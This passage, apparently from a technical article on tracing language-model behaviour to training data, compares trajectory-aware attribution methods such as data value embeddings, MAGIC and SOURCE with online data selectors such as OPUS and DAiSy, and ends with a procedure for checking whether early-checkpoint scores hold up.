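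The step at time 1 initially increases the model's error on the sparrow, but by time 2 it has reduced that error very slightly. The step raises both weights when the model's output for the sparrow is too high. Raising the shared weight increases the error, and raising the other weight reduces it. The increase is larger at first, but later training removes it faster than the reduction. An average of one-step scores can't capture this reversal, however many checkpoints it includes.

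### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, made this calculation practical for a language model. δ_T, which they call the data value embedding of z, doesn't depend on the test example, so they can compute it once and reuse it.

Their method replaces each batch's Hessian with a sum built from the gradients of the examples in the batch. The embedding then satisfies

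e(z) = η∇ℓ(z) − η Σ [∇ℓ(zₖ) · ∇ℓ(z)] e(zₖ)

where the sum runs over all examples zₖ used at later steps, and each gradient is taken at the step that used the example. Every later example with a similar gradient reduces the value of z. An early article on quantum computing, for instance, loses most of its influence if many similar articles follow, but keeps it if there are few others. The program starts from the last step, where the sum is empty, and works backwards through stored, compressed gradients. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, these took up 171 gigabytes.

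Wang, Song and colleagues checked the estimates by removing single examples from the training data of a small network for handwritten digits and retraining it. The estimates from embeddings ranked the effects of removing examples well, while those from the classical influence function correlated only very weakly with the effects.

In the Pythia run, the average influence of a batch on the final model, adjusted for the learning rate, was very high for a brief period at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the early peak to large gradients that set the course of the run. The examples in the middle had smaller gradients, and plenty of similar text came after them.

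Selection may be more worth the extra compute in some of these phases than in others. The researchers trained Pythia-410M with an online method that favours text whose gradients align with those of a validation batch. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as using it throughout. Using it only during the initial peak, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. When average influence is high, a good or bad choice of data has a larger effect on the final model, but the ranking of examples isn't necessarily stable.

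The ranking can still change from one epoch to the next. In a three-epoch run of GPT-2, the test passage was an exact copy of a training passage. The most valuable training example was a passage on the history of a war after the first epoch, and the matching passage after the second and third. The matching passage had come up during the low-influence stretch of the first epoch, and later text had replaced most of its effect.

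The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, although developers usually train language models with Adam. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, extend it to momentum and weight decay. With momentum, each update includes a running total of past gradients, called the velocity, so a skipped example changes the velocity as well as the parameters. If ν is the change in velocity, μ the momentum setting and λ the weight decay, each later step gives

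ν_new = μν + (H + λI)δ

δ_new = δ − ην_new

Weight decay makes a change fade even in directions where the loss is flat. This version still leaves out how Adam rescales each parameter's update.

### SOURCE and MAGIC

SOURCE reduces the work by dividing a run into a few segments and treating the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. Suppose a segment has K steps and a direction has curvature h. An example that contributes the same gradient at every step then has a total effect in that direction of

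η[1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + … + (1 − ηh)^(K−1)] = (1 − (1 − ηh)^K)/h

times its gradient. If the direction is steep or the segment is long, this is close to 1/h, which is the factor in the classical influence function. If ηhK is small, it is close to ηK, and the score is gradient similarity multiplied by a constant. The two older scores are thus opposite extremes of the same formula, and an early checkpoint is usually closer to the gradient-similarity end.

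MAGIC avoids this approximation by computing the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight. It saves intermediate states during training, then differentiates the test loss backwards through every training step, including the optimiser's calculations.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared MAGIC and SOURCE with two single-checkpoint methods in their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data. The first, EK-FAC, is the layer-by-layer approximation to the influence function. The second, TrackStar, also compresses the gradients so that it can handle very large datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it on 400 subsets of the data, and measured the LDS for 50 test passages.

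| Method | Part of training used | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | one checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Following the trajectory clearly helps, but most of the improvement comes only with the exact calculation, which requires a training run set up for the purpose. The original version of MAGIC needs very little disk space but repeats parts of the training, so its compute grows somewhat faster than the number of steps. Quirke and colleagues added a version whose compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, but which stores more states. The number of stored states is roughly the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100 full copies of the model and optimiser.

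### Explaining one run and choosing data for the next

MAGIC's score of 0.983 should not be possible if each retrained model had a new random seed. Vary and colleagues' estimate of seed noise implies a maximum of about 0.85 for GPT-2 on a similar task. The retrained models presumably kept the original seed and data order, so the score measures how well MAGIC explains one particular run. Zhang, Du and colleagues likewise distinguish explaining a specific model from explaining the "average model" that a dataset would produce.

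Someone selecting data for a training run can't wait for a full run of the target model to get the scores. A shorter or smaller run can provide them in time, but even if they are perfectly accurate for that run, they may not hold for the target model's full run.

The scores can carry over when the next run is very similar. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of biosecurity text, and used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. Both runs started from the same pretrained model and used nearly the same data, so this was an easy test of whether scores carry over.

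### Selecting again at every step

Rescoring during training avoids the need to predict a future run, because the model that provides the scores is the one in training. MATES did this every 10,000 steps. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, do it at every step:

1. Before training, find the documents in the corpus that most resemble the validation questions of the target benchmarks, and collect 30 million tokens of them as a reference set.
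2. At each training step, read a group of candidate sequences, for example 32.
3. Run the current model on the first 512 tokens of each candidate and on a small batch from the reference set, and obtain the gradients.
4. Convert each candidate's gradient into the update that the optimiser would make, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
5. Draw half of the candidates one at a time, favouring those with high scores.
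6. Train on the chosen sequences at full length.

The score of candidate z is

score(z) = η u(z) · g − η² u(z) · G

where u(z) is the optimiser's update for z, g is the reference gradient and G is the sum of the updates for the candidates already drawn. The first term is gradient similarity. The second lowers the score of candidates that would repeat what the batch already contains. The chance of drawing a candidate is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

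Wang, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large web corpus. They used AdamW, a common form of the Adam optimiser, and Muon, a newer optimiser that transforms whole weight matrices at once. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks. The static filters scored the corpus once, before training.

| Model and optimiser | Random | Best static filter | OPUS | Random, 60 billion tokens |
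|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
| XL, Muon | 40.29 | 40.74 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 40.38 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 40.43 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

OPUS had the highest average at 30 billion tokens in all four cases. But for GPT-2 XL with Muon, most of the gain comes from one benchmark, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on it was 36.5% with random selection and 48.1% with OPUS, both below chance. That difference accounts for 1.15 of the 1.46 points OPUS gained over random selection. Without that benchmark, OPUS averages 41.0 and a static filter called QuRating averages 41.2. The result for GPT-2 Large with AdamW is more convincing, because OPUS still leads the best static filter by almost a point without the pronoun test.

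The pronoun test also affects the comparison of reference sets. GPT-2 XL averaged 41.75 with the benchmark-like set and 41.03 with an ordinary one. Without the pronoun test, the averages were 41.0 and 41.4, which reverses the order.

Up-to-date scores alone don't guarantee a benefit. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues also tested GREATS, an earlier method that selects examples at every step but treats the optimiser as plain gradient descent. It did worse than random selection in three of the four cases.

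### Equal tokens and equal compute

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues call their comparison compute-matched because every model trained on the same number of tokens. They count scoring separately and put it at 4.7% extra compute, whereas a direct implementation would have made training more than 3.5 times slower. Part of the saving comes from scoring each candidate using only its beginning. For GPT-2 XL, whose training sequences were 6,144 tokens long, the score depended on about 8% of the text.

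The compute used for scoring can easily cancel the benefit of selection. Kaddour et al. (2023, as cited in *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi, 2026) found that the gains from online selection largely vanished for Transformer language models once this compute was counted.

DAiSy reduces that computation by predicting the scores. Ordinary training already computes most of what is needed for the gradient similarity of the examples in each batch. Fan and Jaggi use these similarities to fit a linear model that predicts an example's score from a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes once for every document. Scoring a new candidate then takes a single inner product. At the usual settings, the weight of older values in the fit halves about every 2,800 steps. The extra work during training is about 5.6%, not counting the embeddings.

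In tests on models with 124 and 720 million parameters, DAiSy did better than OPUS, MATES and GREATS, although Fan and Jaggi stopped their OPUS run after roughly 100 GPU-hours, at about 15 billion of the planned 33.6 billion tokens. The most useful comparison is with a static method that ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to those of the reference set. The static method did about as well as DAiSy when each kept a half or a quarter of the candidates. It stopped improving when it kept a sixteenth or less, and DAiSy did better. Updating the scores may therefore matter mainly when selection is strict, since mild selection only requires placing an example in the right part of the ranking.

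Another control is to change the data during training without using any scores. In *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, the static baseline for Llama 3.2 3B reached an accuracy of 0.319 and two offline selectors reached about 0.345. Several online selectors reached about 0.43, but so did random online selection (0.431), so most of the improvement over the baseline must have come from some difference in training other than the scores. On Mistral-7B, random selection was no better than the baseline (0.393 and 0.394), while LESS reached 0.452 and the offline selectors reached 0.419 and 0.429. The scores did help in that case, but most online methods did little or no better than selecting the data once.

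Developers can also score a corpus once with a static method and reuse the scores for many models, whereas OPUS has to score new candidates in every run. Comparisons of single runs don't measure this advantage of static scores.

### What helps now and what helps later

OPUS, GREATS and DAiSy all estimate how much an example will lower the reference loss at the next step. In the two-weight model, if the sparrow were the target, such a method would reject the dog at time 1, even though training on the dog then would have slightly lowered the sparrow's loss by time 2.

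Looking only one step ahead is probably less of a problem towards the end of a run, when few steps remain to change an example's effect. Wang, Song and colleagues also found that late training is one of the periods when selection is most worthwhile. Early in training, a one-step score can be misleading even when it comes from the current model. Looking 100 steps ahead helped only a little in the PDS experiments, and looking ahead exactly is impossible during a run because an example's effect depends on data that the program hasn't selected yet.

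### A check before relying on the scores

A developer can test a planned shortcut on a sample of the data before scoring all of it. Suppose the plan is to score with an early checkpoint and keep the top fifth:

1. Draw 10,000 examples at random from the pool.
2. Train two pilot models with different seeds, and score the sample at an early and a late checkpoint of each.
3. Find the top 2,000 examples in each of the four rankings.
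4. Compare the early selection from one model with the late selection from the other, and measure their overlap.
5. Measure the overlap between the two late selections, and between the two early ones.

To test a small model, the developer compares selections from small and large models instead of early and late checkpoints. The early and late selections should come from different runs because checkpoints from the same run share random variation, which can make them look more alike than they are. Unrelated rankings would share about 20% of their selections, plus or minus one or two percentage points.

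As in the earlier comparison of correlations, the overlap between the two late selections is the ceiling for the early ones. If the overlap between early and late selections falls well short of it, noise in the early scores may be the reason, and averaging over more seeds can reduce that noise. For correlations, a standard correction estimates how well the rankings would agree without noise:

corrected correlation = r(early, late) / √( r(early, early) × r(late, late) )

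If early and late scores correlate at 0.45, the two sets of early scores correlate with each other at 0.5, and the two sets of late scores at 0.6, then the early-late correlation corrected for noise is 0.82. In that case, the early scores are noisy but measure nearly the same thing as the late ones.

Overlap can't show which selection is better, so the developer also needs to train a model on each, and another on a random selection of the same size. These runs should use the largest model the budget allows and repeat the data about as often as the final run will. Each selection needs runs with several seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, a 0.5-point gap between two three-seed averages could easily be chance.

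When the two selections share most of their examples, the models trained on them will probably be too similar to tell apart. The developer can make the test more sensitive by keeping only some of the shared examples, so that the disputed ones have more effect. One model is trained on this smaller shared set plus the examples that only the early checkpoint chose, and the other on the same set plus those that only the late checkpoint chose. If the two models perform equally well and both beat the random selection, the developer can use the early scores even if the rankings disagree. If neither beats it, a later checkpoint is unlikely to help, and the developer should change the score or the reference set.
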